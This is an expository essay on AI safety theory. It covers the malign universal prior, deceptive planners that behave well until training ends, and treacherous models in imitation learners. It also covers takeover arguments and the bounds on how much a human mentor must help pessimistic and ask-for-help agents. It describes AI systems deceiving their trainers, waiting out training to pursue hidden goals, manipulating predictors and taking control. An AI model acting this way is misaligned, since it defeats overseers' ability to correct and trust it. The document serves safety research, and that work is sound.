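Christiano's 2016 argument is about a predictor that uses the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior. Mark Xu gives a fuller version in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. Xu starts by imagining a version of the programming language Python in which programmers must type every letter ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost any program in it is to type one command this way and have that command run ordinary Python code from inside quotation marks. The shortest program for a task may therefore do the task indirectly, by running a completely different system.

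In the same way, the shortest program that predicts what a person will type next might simulate another universe whose inhabitants have simulated ours. A universe with simple laws takes few bits to specify, and if it runs for long enough, intelligent beings may evolve in it. If they realise that their physics is simple enough for universal predictors elsewhere to give their universe some weight, they could try to influence those predictors. They would find a place in their universe that a short program might read data from, and write accurate predictions of our data there. At an important moment, they would write something else, such as a prediction that leads people to build a machine that serves the beings.

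Xu's example of such a place is on the Moon. Some program simulates our universe and, from 2100, prints a 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there isn't. People could control its output by moving iron.

Xu also roughly estimated the program's length. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few fixed rules. Those rules, a starting pattern and a way to read out data might take about 16 bytes, and Xu puts the range for a universe with intelligent beings at 10 to 1,000 bytes. Any program that fits the data behind an important real decision would need perhaps a million bytes, so adding such a universe would lengthen it very little.

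The beings would also have an advantage over a program that describes our universe without accounting for who will use the prediction. They could ignore data that nobody uses for anything important, which Xu guesses could make them a thousand times more influential on important predictions. They could also concentrate on predictors that favour universes like theirs, which Xu guesses could make them a million to a billion times more influential.

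Xu argues that a program that predicts honestly and then turns harmful need not be longer than one that stays honest, because nobody has to write the change into it. The program only specifies a universe, and the beings who evolve there work out the strategy themselves.

Cohen and Hutter reply that a program can get the same advantage without the beings. To choose what to write, the beings must sample from some distribution over worlds that are important and open to manipulation. Another program could sample from that distribution directly and fit the data just as well, without including anyone who wants to mislead the predictor. Cohen and Hutter claim that this program would also be much simpler. They add that if the simplest explanation did include the beings, people should conclude that everything they have ever seen comes from such beings.

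Cohen put numbers on this in *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like* (2021), where he and Christiano argued at length in the comments. These are his best guesses:

| What the program must specify | Bits |
|---|---|
| A universe where intelligent beings emerge | 18 |
| That its output has not begun before they can influence it | 18 |
| That they guess correctly where the output is read from | 25 (at first 40) |
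| That they decide to imitate important data | 15 |
| That they later decide to mislead the predictor | 5 |
| **Total with the beings** | **81** |
| **Sampling important data directly** | **30** |

The difference of 51 bits would make the beings about two million billion times less probable than the direct program. But Cohen gave wide ranges for these guesses. The direct program might take from 18 to 100 bits, and the low ends of the ranges for the beings add up to only 44, so the beings could be more probable than the direct program.

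Christiano disputed several of the numbers. The 15 and 5 bits imply that only one civilisation in a million would try this, which he found surprisingly low. He also expected that a short program could search for a deliberately sent signal more easily than for data on which an important decision depends.

Cohen also objected that the beings can't see which part of their universe the program reads. In his example, the output depends on 80 instructions with three options each, which makes about 10³⁸ possibilities, and none of them changes anything the beings can observe. Christiano answered that they could send the message through many likely channels at once, such as the highest-energy events in their universe or patterns in star-sized clumps of matter. They would only have to do better than the tiny share of programs that happen to read from one particular camera on Earth.

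Christiano's answer addresses the problem of the unknown channel but not the direct program, which doesn't need a channel that anyone can control. Settling the dispute therefore requires knowing which of two very abstract descriptions is shorter, and nobody knows how to measure that.

The beings also need to understand the predictor well enough to influence it, with less computing power than the predictor has. A contributor to *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* thinks they could, because different ways to solve the same problem often vary greatly in efficiency. But a predictor that a real computer could run would have to leave out programs that simulate a universe for billions of years. The argument is a bigger problem for the idealised designs, whose guarantees rely on the universal prior, than for the neural networks that developers train today.

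### Behaving well until training ends

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues described a danger that doesn't require a universal predictor. During training, a network might contain a planner with its own goal. If the planner predicts that bad behaviour would cause the training process to change it, it has a reason to behave well until training is over and pursue its goal afterwards.

Cohen and Hutter note that the 2019 paper's examples all involved reinforcement learning, although Hubinger believes the argument applies to any kind of machine learning. In their adaptation to imitation, one part of the network works out what a human would do, and another part, the planner, decides whether to use the answer. During training, the planner always uses it. The network then predicts human behaviour as well as an honest network would, so no one can tell the two apart by their training scores. Hubinger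 and colleagues argued that this might happen, not that it was likely.

Cohen and Hutter first question where the planner's beliefs would come from. It has to know that it runs on a machine on Earth, that its outputs affect how training changes it, and that deployment will follow training. But after each prediction, the training process adjusts the network's *parameters*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and nothing the planner has learned shows that its world continues beyond that point. The planner also needs some idea of what "it" is, which a chess program doesn't need to choose good moves.

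This reply was more convincing when few texts discussed how developers train AI. A network that predicts what people write about machine learning must represent how training and deployment work. Predicting text still doesn't require the network to apply this knowledge to itself, but it would not have to discover the facts from scratch.

The other reply is that training would gradually destroy the planner. During training, the planner only approves the imitation, which Cohen and Hutter say takes no intelligence. Training would therefore replace the planner with something that always says yes, or use its parameters to improve the imitation. The planner could not protect its parameters through its choice of outputs, because any output other than approval would reveal it.

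Would the usual training method really have this effect? It is called *gradient descent*, and it changes each parameter according to how much a small change in that parameter would improve the prediction. Suppose the planner sets a number a, and the network follows the imitation with weight

1 / (1 + e^(−a))

and the planner's own preference with the remaining weight. If a is 2, the weight on the imitation is 0.88, and a small change in a makes a noticeable difference. If a is 20, the weight is within about two billionths of 1, and small changes in a have almost no effect. Gradient descent then leaves the planner nearly untouched. Cohen and Hutter write that the update to the planner's parameters is very unlikely to be exactly zero, but an extremely small update might not destroy it before training ends.

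Two other facts support their case. The first is that many developers use *weight decay*, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. If it removes one part in 100,000 each time, a parameter that does nothing useful halves in about 69,000 steps. When *a* falls far enough to affect the predictions, gradient descent pushes it up again, but this preserves only the "yes" and not the planning behind it. The second is that gradient descent can't improve something that has no effect on predictions, so the planner would have to become capable before it settled into approving everything.

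The planner is harder to remove if it shares machinery with the imitation. An imitator needs to simulate human planning anyway, so the harmful part might be little more than a goal and a connection to the output. Cohen and Hutter compare this case to a network that learns to identify the subjects of pictures and the artists behind audio recordings. If its developers stop training it on audio, it gradually gets worse at recognising the artists, because training adapts the shared parameters to pictures. This shows that an unused skill tends to fade, but not that it will disappear soon enough. Cohen and Hutter say their argument is not conclusive and depends on how a network is built.

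### Harmful models in the imitator's top set

The imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda published in 2022 can be safe even if some of its mentor models are harmful. Cohen presented the design on the Alignment Forum in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), and Christiano, Hubinger and others questioned him about it there. The *inner alignment problem* is that training may produce a system with goals of its own, even when the training objective is good.

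Suppose the imitator has two models of its mentor left, an honest one with a weight of 0.25 and a traitor with a weight of 0.75, perhaps because the traitor's program is shorter. They make the same predictions for a thousand steps, so Bayes' rule doesn't change their weights. At the next step, the traitor predicts with certainty that the mentor will transfer all the company's money abroad, and the honest model gives this a probability of 0. An ordinary Bayesian imitator takes the weighted average of their predictions and makes the transfer with probability 0.75. Cohen and colleagues' design uses the lower probability, 0, and defers to the mentor. The mentor does something else, and the traitor's weight falls to 0.

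Hubinger suggested that many harmful models might all imitate the mentor perfectly until the true model had dropped out of the top set, and then turn harmful together. Cohen replied that this won't happen if α is low enough. Models that make the same predictions as the true model can't gain posterior weight relative to it, and Theorem 2 limits the chance that the true model ever drops out.

Cohen then considered what a harmful model could do. If the true model stays in the top set, any attempt to cause harm will only alert the mentor. The harmful model can slightly lower the probability of an action the mentor might take that conflicts with its goals. Otherwise it can wait in case the operators get tired of answering questions and quietly raise α. The theorem doesn't protect against operators who raise α.

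Christiano mainly questioned how many harmful models there might be. Cohen expected the honest model to be simpler than a harmful one, because a harmful model must both predict the mentor correctly and determine when to stop doing so. Christiano replied that a program can be shorter than one of its parts, for example if it generates that part by running something else. If a model of a person takes a trillion bits, he would not be surprised to find a harmful model 100 bits shorter. There could then be around 2¹⁰⁰ harmful models simpler than the honest one. The safety guarantee would still hold with a small enough α, but the mentor might have to answer an enormous number of questions, as the next section explains.

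Hubinger accused Cohen of having "assumed the entire inner alignment problem away", because he thought the trained system itself had to be a perfect Bayesian. He withdrew the objection after learning that Bayes' rule described the training process, but he still thought most of the danger came from the ways gradient descent differs from Bayes' rule. Gradient descent produces one network rather than a weighted list of alternatives that can disagree. Vanessa Kosoy, another participant, suggested training several networks and checking whether they agree. Hubinger answered that networks trained by the same method tend to behave alike, so they might share the same hidden fault.

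Rohin Shah's view lies between these positions. He thought the design did something "solution-like" about the problem but mostly did not address what makes it hard in practice. This is a fair assessment. The theorem protects against the patient traitor, including the version with Christiano's simulated beings, if the imitator keeps the true mentor policy in its top set. An ordinary neural network has no top set, so it lacks this protection.

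### Perfect plans and fictional machines

David Krueger argued in 2019 that "achieve X in the best possible way" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would". If some of the recorded actions fit both descriptions, an imitator might adopt the simpler one. In a similar situation later, it would look for the best possible way to achieve X, which might involve taking control of humanity.

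Cohen and Hutter reply that the imitator has to explain all its data, and that a theory in which people behave like people in most situations but plan perfectly in a few would be strangely cumbersome. They also argue that no human has ever acted optimally in the relevant sense. Someone who spends hours on the wording of a paper is trying very hard, but doesn't try to take over the world to ensure the paper is good.

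This is a strong reply to the extreme case, but a milder version of Krueger's argument is more plausible. People play noughts and crosses perfectly, so an imitator could learn the rule "play the best move" and then apply it to a game where humans make mistakes. It would then play that game better than its mentor, which is a failure of imitation but much less serious than a catastrophe.

Branwen's argument comes from a 2022 short story in which an imitator of human text infers that its recent actions are part of the origin story of a superintelligent AI. It then continues the story the way it predicts such a story would go, ending with the AI taking over the world. Cohen and Hutter think an imitator would rarely make this inference without encouragement. But someone could encourage it deliberately, as the creator of ChaosGPT did in 2023 by giving a language model agent the goal of destroying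 humanity.

Even then, they argue, the imitator would only write what a human author would write. An author can write that the machine takes over the world but can't supply a working plan. If a novelist wrote such a story on a keyboard connected to the internet, the character would not take over the real world.

The reply answers the worry about world domination, but not the worry about smaller harms. Humans know how to write a blackmail letter or a command that deletes files, so an imitator playing the role of a rogue machine could send such a letter or run such a command if it had access to email or a command line. The reply also assumes that humans wrote the imitator's training text. The internet now contains a great deal of AI-written text, so a model trained on internet text partly imitates AI systems.

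### Ordinary people, many times over

When Cohen and Hutter's paper appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter agreed that imitators are probably safe but thought the paper gave the wrong reason, because history reflects what people were able to do, not what they wanted to do. The commenter would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people were willing to take $10 trillion without broad consent if they could get away with it. In the commenter's view, imitators are safe because they won't have godlike powers, and relying on a system's weakness is a poor long-term strategy.

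Another reader replied that rich people seldom take great risks to become far richer, and that any one imitator would have to contend with many others. Both points are reasonable if the imitators copy different people, but less reassuring if most of them copy the same person.

A second commenter pointed out that some people, including some religious extremists, do want mass death. The reply was that such groups can't afford to train the most powerful models, because Gemini, Google's language model, cost $630 million. But a group doesn't need to train a model if it can use somebody else's. An imitator that has learned from everyone's writing can imitate a terrorist if a user asks it to. The designs with a single trusted mentor avoid this problem as long as the designers choose the mentor well and the imitator learns from nobody else.

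Even if the mentor is well chosen, a developer can run a million copies of the imitator, so small risks add up. Suppose that someone in a responsible job has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of doing something seriously harmful. A million copies would do about 100 such things a year, on average. If each copy worked 100 times as fast as the person, the figure would be about 10,000. This calculation treats each copy's risk separately. If the copies all respond to the same temptation in the same way, harm will occur on fewer occasions, but a million copies may act harmfully at once.

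The theorems about the imitator don't remove this problem, because they compare an imitator with a mentor who is in the same position and acts at the same steps. A million fast copies of the imitator should be compared with a million fast copies of the mentor, which nobody has ever observed. The historical argument is also weaker here. A person who wants to seize power usually needs soldiers, officials and supporters, who have their own interests and may refuse to help. Copies of one person may agree with each other much more easily.

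The argument about extinction holds up better. If a person would hate to see everyone die, so would their copies. However, Cohen and Hutter's claim doesn't cover a gradual loss of human control, which could happen without any copy wanting to harm people. The first commenter expects humans to become an ever smaller part of a world run mostly by AI, and compares them to hunter-gatherers faced with industrial societies.

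### Why deployed models are a weak test

The language models that people use every day can't settle these questions, because they are not pure imitators. They start out as predictors of mostly human text, but developers then train them further with rewards. *The Best Way to Align an LLM* describes this as starting reinforcement learning from a learned simulation of human behaviour that can already act as an agent. The further training can undo what the model learned by imitation. An agent that learned *Pac-Man* from players who avoided eating the ghosts will probably start eating them once it is rewarded for a high score.

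If a deployed model deceives its users, the cause may be the reward training rather than the imitation. Højmark and colleagues found that later versions of o3 focused more on what the grader would reward, which shows that such training can change a model's behaviour considerably. Good behaviour may also come from reward training, because developers use rewards to make models polite and honest.

A *base model*, which developers have trained only to predict text, is a better test, but it is still imperfect because it has learned from novelists, fraudsters and people arguing about rogue AI rather than from one trusted mentor. If it writes a threat to avoid being shut down, it may be continuing the text as a human author would. That would support Branwen's argument but wouldn't be evidence of a hidden planner. Researchers can test Branwen's idea directly by training base models that differ only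 in how much of their training text is about dangerous AI, then comparing how they behave.

Hubinger's scenario is much harder to test this way, because a planner waiting for deployment would behave well in any test it believed was part of its training. Researchers would have to look for the planner inside the network or convince it that training was over.

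## How much human help the designs need, and for how long

The imitator is protected against a treacherous model that waits before acting only if a human mentor answers when its models disagree. The pessimistic agents need a mentor to take over when they lose confidence. Each design has a theorem showing that the agent defers to the mentor less often as it learns. The theorems differ greatly in how fast this happens, and none identifies a time after which the mentor is no longer needed.

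### The imitator's questions

Let θ be the probability that the imitator defers to the mentor at a given step. In their paper on the imitator, Cohen and colleagues proved that the expected sum of θ³ over the imitator's life is at most s, the same s as in their other theorems. It is roughly proportional to 1/(wα³). Since the sum is finite, θ can't stay above any fixed level forever. Each step with θ at 10% or more adds at least 0.001 to the sum, so the expected number of such steps is at most 1,000 × s. But the mentor's total work can still grow without limit. If θ were t^(−0.4) at step t, the cubes would have a finite sum, yet the mentor would act about 6,600 times in the first million steps and about 420,000 times in the first billion. In general, the theorem implies that the mentor acts on average at most s^(1/3) × T^(2/3) times in the first T steps.

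The limit on deferrals is weak when s is large. In the earlier example with three mentor models, where w is 0.1 and α is 0.001, s is about 500 billion. The limit is larger than the number of steps until about step 500 billion. After a million billion steps, it still allows the imitator to defer 8% of the time.

Dividing α by ten multiplies s by a thousand. Because α must be well below w, s grows roughly with the fourth power of 1/w. If the mentor's true policy takes 20 more bits to write down, s becomes about 10²⁴ times larger.

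This is why Christiano's guess about harmful models matters for the mentor's workload. Suppose 2¹⁰⁰ harmful mentor models each start with more weight than the honest one. Any top set that includes the honest model then includes all the harmful ones too. If they all start making harmful predictions at the same step, a single answer from the mentor can eliminate them. If each starts at a different step, the mentor has to expose them one by one, which takes about 10³⁰ answers. The theorem has to cover every such case, and its bound here is over 10¹²⁰.

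Cohen and colleagues argue informally that some training beforehand, with the mentor choosing every action, can often avoid the worst case. If half the models confidently predict the wrong action at each step, the true policy's weight nearly doubles per step, so about 20 steps can take it from one in a million to nearly 1. But if the other models make their first mistakes one at a time, the true policy's weight hardly rises. Training beforehand therefore helps least against treacherous models that wait before deviating from the mentor, which cause the most concern, because they would make their mistakes in this second way.

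### From no rate to a rate

Cohen and Hutter proved only that the probability that their 2020 agent defers to a human tends to zero, not how quickly it falls. For example, a probability of 1/ln(ln t) tends to zero, but it is still 33% at step one billion and 18% at step 10¹⁰⁰. They would have preferred finite bounds, but knew of none for agents in general environments, except on how well an agent predicts the results of its own behaviour.

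Ebtekar and Cohen say one source of the difficulty is that, under a universal prior, an agent's confidence in a statement about the whole future, such as "all future rewards will be non-negative", can grow more slowly than any computable function. Its confidence about the near future typically grows much sooner. Because later rewards are discounted, they could base the Golden Handcuffs proof on the near future alone.

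The proof adds up the probabilities the agent gives to a negative reward at each step. The true environment never produces a negative reward, so it gains weight over the models that predicted one. If the agent gives probability p to a negative reward at the next step, the logarithm of the true environment's weight rises by at least p on average. That weight starts at w and can't exceed 1, so the probabilities add up to at most ln(1/w) on average over the agent's whole life. If w is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the limit is about 69.

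The agent hands over for safety when its expected value is −1 or less, and this requires a substantial believed chance of a loss fairly soon. The limit on false alarms therefore also limits the expected number of safety hand-overs, which is at most

L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w)

With L at 999, γ at 0.9 and w at 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the bound is about 690,000 steps over the agent's entire life. The bound is proportional to L, so it rises to about 690 million steps if L is a million. Each extra bit in the description of a catastrophe doubles the L that the agent needs.

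The true number may be much lower. With L at 999, the theorem about stopping probabilities requires the agent to hand over fewer than 500 times, because those probabilities add up to less than 1 and the threshold is at least 0.002. Any other safety hand-overs would come from more ordinary doubts about future rewards, which are probably most common early on.

### The exploration schedule

Most of the Golden Handcuffs mentor's work would come from exploration rather than emergencies. Whenever the agent is in control at step t, it starts an exploratory period with probability t^(−1/3), and the mentor then acts for

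ln t / (6(1 − γ))

steps. With γ at 0.9, the probability near step one million is 1% and a period lasts about 23 steps. The agent therefore acts for 99 steps on average before the mentor acts for 23, which gives the mentor about 19% of all steps. Near step one billion, the probability is 0.1%, a period lasts about 35 steps, and the mentor's share is about 3%.

Over T steps, the mentor's total exploratory work grows in proportion to T^(2/3) log T. On this schedule, the mentor would take about 235,000 of the first million steps and about 45 million of the first billion. If each step lasted one second, those 45 million steps would be about six years of full-time work, spread over 32 years.

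An agent that plans further ahead needs longer demonstrations. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the mentor would take about 70% of steps near step one million and 26% near step one billion.

Designers could shorten the schedule without losing the safety result, which covers only what the agent does when it acts for itself. But they would lose the guarantee that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor at almost every step. That guarantee takes effect very slowly. With a single mentor, γ = 0.9, L = 999 and w = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the bound on the agent's total shortfall is uninformative until after about 10²⁵ steps.

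### Deferring when there is something to learn

Under a fixed schedule, an agent defers to the mentor whether or not it has anything to learn. Cohen and colleagues proposed an agent called Mentee in response to their result about fatal curiosity. Mentee instead estimates how much its beliefs would change if the mentor took over for periods of various lengths. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to defer.

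Mentee's initial beliefs have finite *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn. If its probability of deferring kept returning to, for example, 10%, it would eventually learn more than that finite amount. The probability must therefore tend to zero, although the theorem gives no rate. The mentor protects Mentee only while Mentee explores. Cohen and colleagues warn that Mentee could still destroy itself by acting on something it had wrongly generalised.

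Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) describe a related agent with a definite rate in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*. The agent's computer is in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages and types in its rewards. The agent works in episodes of limited length and tries to maximise only the current episode's reward. It can't affect the outside world until the operator opens the door, which ends the episode. By then it has all the reward it cares about, so power over the outside world is of no use to it, which is why they call it "unambitious".

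A separate human mentor takes over for whole episodes. The probability p of this is η times the information that the agent expects to gain, up to a maximum of 1, and the designers choose η. The agent therefore expects to gain at least p/η when the mentor takes over, which happens with probability p, so each episode brings at least p²/η on average. Since the total can't exceed the entropy of the initial beliefs, the expected sum of p² is at most

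η × entropy / (starting weight of the true environment × starting weight of the true mentor policy)

The mentor therefore controls at most a constant times √N of the first N episodes, a bound that grows more slowly than the imitator's T^(2/3). If η is 1, the entropy is 100 nats and both weights are 0.1, the mentor controls at most 10% of the first million episodes. If both weights are instead one in a million, the bound is uninformative until after 10¹⁴ episodes.

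Cohen and colleagues suggest that many copies of the agent could share one mentor. This works best if the copies ask for help at different times. If each of 50 copies independently asks 1% of the time, two or more will ask at once about 9% of the time. If something new happens to all of them together, they may all ask at once.

Besides the mentor, this design needs a human operator to provide the reward when the agent's output is something like a research proposal or a complicated argument, which a person has to judge. A program can provide the reward for simple tasks. The operator's work doesn't diminish as the agent learns.

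### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Vanessa Kosoy's *delegative reinforcement learning* (2019) is an earlier design with a bound on *regret*, the reward the agent loses compared with a chosen standard. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent takes an action in a state only if it has seen the mentor take that action there. The mentor must take only safe actions and must have some chance of taking the best one. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that the agent can then do better than the mentor, and that its average regret goes to zero as the discount factor approaches 1.

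The agent can need a lot of human help even in a small environment. If the mentor takes the best action in some state one time in a hundred, the agent has to defer there about 100 times, on average, before it sees that action. The regret bound also grows in proportion to the number of states, so it is of little use in a complex environment, where states rarely repeat.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner that judges whether situations are similar instead of waiting for an exact match. At each step, the learner sees an input and either acts or asks the mentor. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, but the learner never observes that probability. The product of these probabilities is its chance of getting through all T steps without catastrophe.

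Their first result is that if the learner asks for help on an ever smaller fraction of steps, its chance of catastrophe approaches 1 in the worst case, even if the mentor would never cause one. Suppose the inputs are points on a line divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe and the other has an average 0.0025% risk of catastrophe. Knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help in any other. A learner that asks 1,000 times in a million steps has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. It will be wrong about 450,000 times, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about one in 77,000.

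To get a positive result, Plaut and colleagues add two assumptions. The first is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that standard methods could learn if no mistake were catastrophic. The second, which they call *local generalization*, is that using the mentor's answer for a similar input adds a risk at most proportional to the distance between the two inputs. The learner keeps a weighted list of candidate policies and asks the mentor for help at random times to find out which are right. It also asks whenever it is considering an action that it has not seen the mentor take on a close enough input.

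If n numbers describe each input, the number of questions grows roughly as

T^((4n+1)/(4n+2))

and the gap between the learner's and the mentor's chances of avoiding catastrophe shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)). Leaving out constants and logarithms, a task of a million steps needs about 100,000 questions if n is 1, but about 720,000 if n is 10. With n at 10, the learner asks on fewer than 10% of steps only if the task lasts more than 10⁴² steps.

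The method needs only a way to describe inputs so that those with similar descriptions call for similar actions. The descriptions could be much shorter than the raw data, but a suitable way to describe inputs may be hard to find, since two emails that differ only by the word "not" can need opposite replies.

The 2025 paper extends the approach to agents that must also earn reward while their actions have permanent effects. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same initial state, so an agent that wrecks itself early falls short by everything the mentor would have gone on to earn. The theorems for Cohen and Hutter's agent instead compare the two from whatever state the agent has reached. Plaut and colleagues object that this comparison, like strong asymptotic optimality, can count an agent stuck in a trap as a success.

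They proved that average regret and the rate of asking for help can both go to zero, even with infinitely many states and no resets. However, total regret may grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). If n is 10, this is about 530,000 over a million steps, again ignoring constants. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, that is more than half the largest possible total.

The table compares the limits on the mentor's work, without constants where it describes growth.

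| Design | Limit on the mentor's work | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Imitator | T^(2/3) of the first T steps | The constant can be astronomically large |
| 2020 pessimistic agent | Probability of deferring tends to zero | Any rate |
| Mentee | Probability of deferring tends to zero | Any rate, and safety when Mentee acts alone |
| Unambitious agent | √N of the first N episodes | The operator's work |
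| Golden Handcuffs, exploration | T^(2/3) log T of the first T steps | The total never stops growing |
| Golden Handcuffs, safety | L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w) steps in a lifetime, on average | When the last hand-over will come |
| Plaut and colleagues (2024) | T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) questions in T steps | Whether similar inputs call for similar actions |

### Why the mentor can't leave

Cohen and colleagues say the obvious downside of their imitator is that "the training never ends". New kinds of situation keep arising. An agent that has handled a company's invoices for ten years may still encounter its first invoice in a new currency or its first customer who has died. Such events are easy to describe, so they are the kind most likely to make a pessimistic agent hand over to a human. The result about base policies showed that some simple event is always still to come.

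The Golden Handcuffs agent should need only a finite number of safety hand-overs to its mentor, but nobody can tell which will be the last, so a year without one doesn't prove that the mentor is no longer needed.

Cohen and colleagues say that the unambitious agent's owners could dismiss its mentor once they were satisfied with its work, and would lose only the guarantee of further improvement. That is reasonable because the mentor is there to teach the agent, whose safety depends on the sealed room. But the imitator and the pessimistic agents call on the mentor when nobody should trust them to act alone. Their owners would have to replace the mentor with something else, such as a rule to do nothing, which would be unsafe if the agent were driving a car.

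A trusted AI system could serve as the mentor and save human labour. The designers would then need good evidence that this system was safe in every situation the agent might hand to it.

### Experiments with asking for help

The simulated travel agency gives some idea of the labour an imitator might save. The imitator deferred to its mentor about 487 times per run, while clients needed about 12,300 recommendations. If each took five minutes, a person would spend about 41 hours answering the imitator's questions, compared with about 1,000 hours doing the whole job. The mentor was a program, so the simulation didn't account for human fatigue.

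Cohen and colleagues review several earlier experiments in which imitators asked for help when they were uncertain, and report that the imitators needed few demonstrations and lost little performance. All of the experiments used environments that restart. In one, by Hoque and colleagues in 2021, the imitator interrupts the mentor less often because it starts asking for help when its estimated error passes one threshold and keeps asking until the error falls below a lower one. This requires more actions from the mentor in total, but may be a good trade for a person with other work to do.

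Cohen and colleagues tested an approximation of Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid with reward dispensers and traps. An agent that fell into a trap received a reward of −30 forever. The mentor, again a program, avoided the traps and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee deferred on 6.7% of steps, with a spread of 2.5 percentage points. It earned more than three agents that explored on their own until they fell into traps. Deferring still had a noticeable drawback at this small scale, because the probability of deferring fell slowly and the mentor sometimes led Mentee away from a dispenser it had already found.

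An older method, Human Intervention RL (Saunders et al., 2018), tries to replace the human overseer altogether. A person at first blocks catastrophic actions, and the developers use those decisions to train an AI overseer that takes over. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that the overseer must recognise every catastrophic action, whereas the mentor in their design only needs to know a safe one.

### What the mentor has to be able to do

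The theorems assume that the mentor chooses the next action before anything else happens. That is realistic if the agent writes emails and a step can wait until the morning. But if a step lasts a tenth of a second, a 23-step exploratory period of the Golden Handcuffs agent lasts 2.3 seconds, which is hardly enough time for a person to understand the situation. A safety hand-over can be even shorter, because it lasts only one step unless the agent's expected value stays low.

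Cohen and colleagues accept that if a mentor can reliably recognise dangerous actions as they arise, blocking those actions is better than taking over, because it disturbs a successful agent less. If the mentor can't be expected to recognise them reliably, the mentor has to act in the agent's place. That requires finding a safe action, which may depend on understanding what the agent has been doing.

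Ebtekar and Cohen say researchers need to study whether mentors can stay safe in situations other policies have created. Suppose an accountant with a perfect record takes over from an agent halfway through 400 linked transfers, and either finishing or stopping might bankrupt the company. The accountant's record comes from situations the accountant created, so it is weak evidence of how safely they would handle this one.

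A tiny risk adds up over many hand-overs. If the mentor has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster each time the agent hands over control, the chance of at least one disaster in 690,000 hand-overs is about 50%.

Having several mentors makes it easier to find one who is available, but it weakens the protection. The Golden Handcuffs agent can become willing to cause an event after any one of its mentors has caused it, even if that mentor was reckless and all the others would have refused. Plaut and colleagues think high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe. If no such mentor exists, they write, "perhaps it is better to avoid the application altogether".

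## How far the agents can outperform the humans they learn from

For the reward-seeking designs, the theorems guarantee that an agent will eventually do about as well as its mentor. They don't rule out better performance, which would make the human help easier to justify, but they don't guarantee it.

### At least as good as the mentor

Cohen and Hutter proved in Corollary 6 that their 2020 agent eventually matches or exceeds its mentor. For any margin, such as 0.01, there is, with probability 1, a time after which the agent's policy is never worse than the mentor's by more than that margin, when both start from the agent's current situation.

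This follows from a broader theorem about what the agent believes its mentor could achieve. Suppose the agent's policy has a value of 0.6, but one combination of world-model and mentor-model predicts that the mentor would achieve 0.8. As long as this combination keeps some weight, the agent will occasionally sample it and defer to the mentor. Either the results contradict the prediction and the combination loses its weight, or the agent's top models all come to assign the mentor's policy a value of 0.8 and the agent adopts it. The true combination never loses all its weight, so the agent must eventually match the real mentor.

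Ebtekar and Cohen proved a similar result for the Golden Handcuffs agent. They also showed that, ignoring smaller factors, the agent falls noticeably short of its best mentor on at most about T^(2/3) of the first T steps.

With several mentors, this standard is higher than it sounds because the best mentor can change. Suppose one mentor earns 0.9 per step on invoices and 0.3 on contracts, and another does the reverse. If the work switches between invoices and contracts every thousand steps and γ is 0.9, the agent has to earn close to 0.9 most of the time, while each mentor alone would average 0.6. But if the work switches at every step, the guarantee is only about 0.62, because it compares the agent with a single mentor who carries on from that point, and neither mentor does well two steps in a row.

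### The coin-flip example

In Cohen and Hutter's earlier example of the coin-flipping mentor, the agent provably overtakes its mentor. Heads earns a reward of 1 and tails earns 1/2, so the mentor's value is always 3/4.

The agent's own policy involves no chance, so it might try to match the mentor by alternating heads and tails. That would average 3/4 over time. But just before each tails, the agent's value would be

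1/2 + 1/2 × γ/(1 + γ)

because the lower reward comes first and counts for more. With γ at 0.9, this is about 0.737. Corollary 6 rules it out, since the agent's value must stay at 3/4 or above at every step, apart from a margin that shrinks to nothing. The agent has to make up for each tails with extra heads.

The proof shows that when γ is 0.9, if we count from any tails, heads must outnumber tails within 48 steps. In the long run, at least 1/2 + 1/96 of the agent's choices, or about 51%, are therefore heads. Its average reward is then at least 0.755, compared with the mentor's 0.75.

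This lead is tiny, but the actual lead could be much larger. A mildly pessimistic agent would probably choose heads nearly every time once its top models gave matching predictions of what each choice earns. The mentor has already demonstrated both choices, so the agent can outperform the mentor just by making the better choice more often.

Nobody has proved that the agent gains such a lead in complicated environments. Cohen and Hutter know of only one stronger performance guarantee for agents in general environments, asymptotic optimality, which makes an agent explore until it has destroyed itself or can no longer do so.

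### Patterns that people overlook

Cohen and Hutter rely on an informal argument for anything more complicated than a coin. An agent with no pessimism follows its most probable world-model, which makes it close to optimal by definition. People don't seem to act optimally, so this agent should beat them at most tasks. Unless performance drops suddenly as pessimism increases, a more pessimistic agent should still do modestly better than a human mentor.

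Cohen and Hutter suggest a way to guess how far a pessimistic agent could outperform the humans it learns from. If the agent's observations support a generalisation with more than 99% confidence, a 99% pessimistic agent should roughly act on it. How far it outperforms people then depends on how often they miss patterns that are 99% likely to be real, given what they have seen. Cohen and Hutter "hesitantly" answer that this happens very often.

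Suppose an agent buys parts for a factory, and one supplier usually delivers late three times in ten. The agent considers the hypothesis that this rises to nine times in ten after a public holiday, and at first thinks this is a thousand times less likely than no change. Each late delivery after a holiday triples the odds in favour of the hypothesis, so after eleven in a row the agent is more than 99% confident of a pattern that a manager with hundreds of suppliers might never notice.

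The rule is rough because the agent ranks world-models one at a time. If many similar models predict the true pattern and split the weight among them, a single model that contradicts the pattern can stay among the top models with far less than 1% of the weight.

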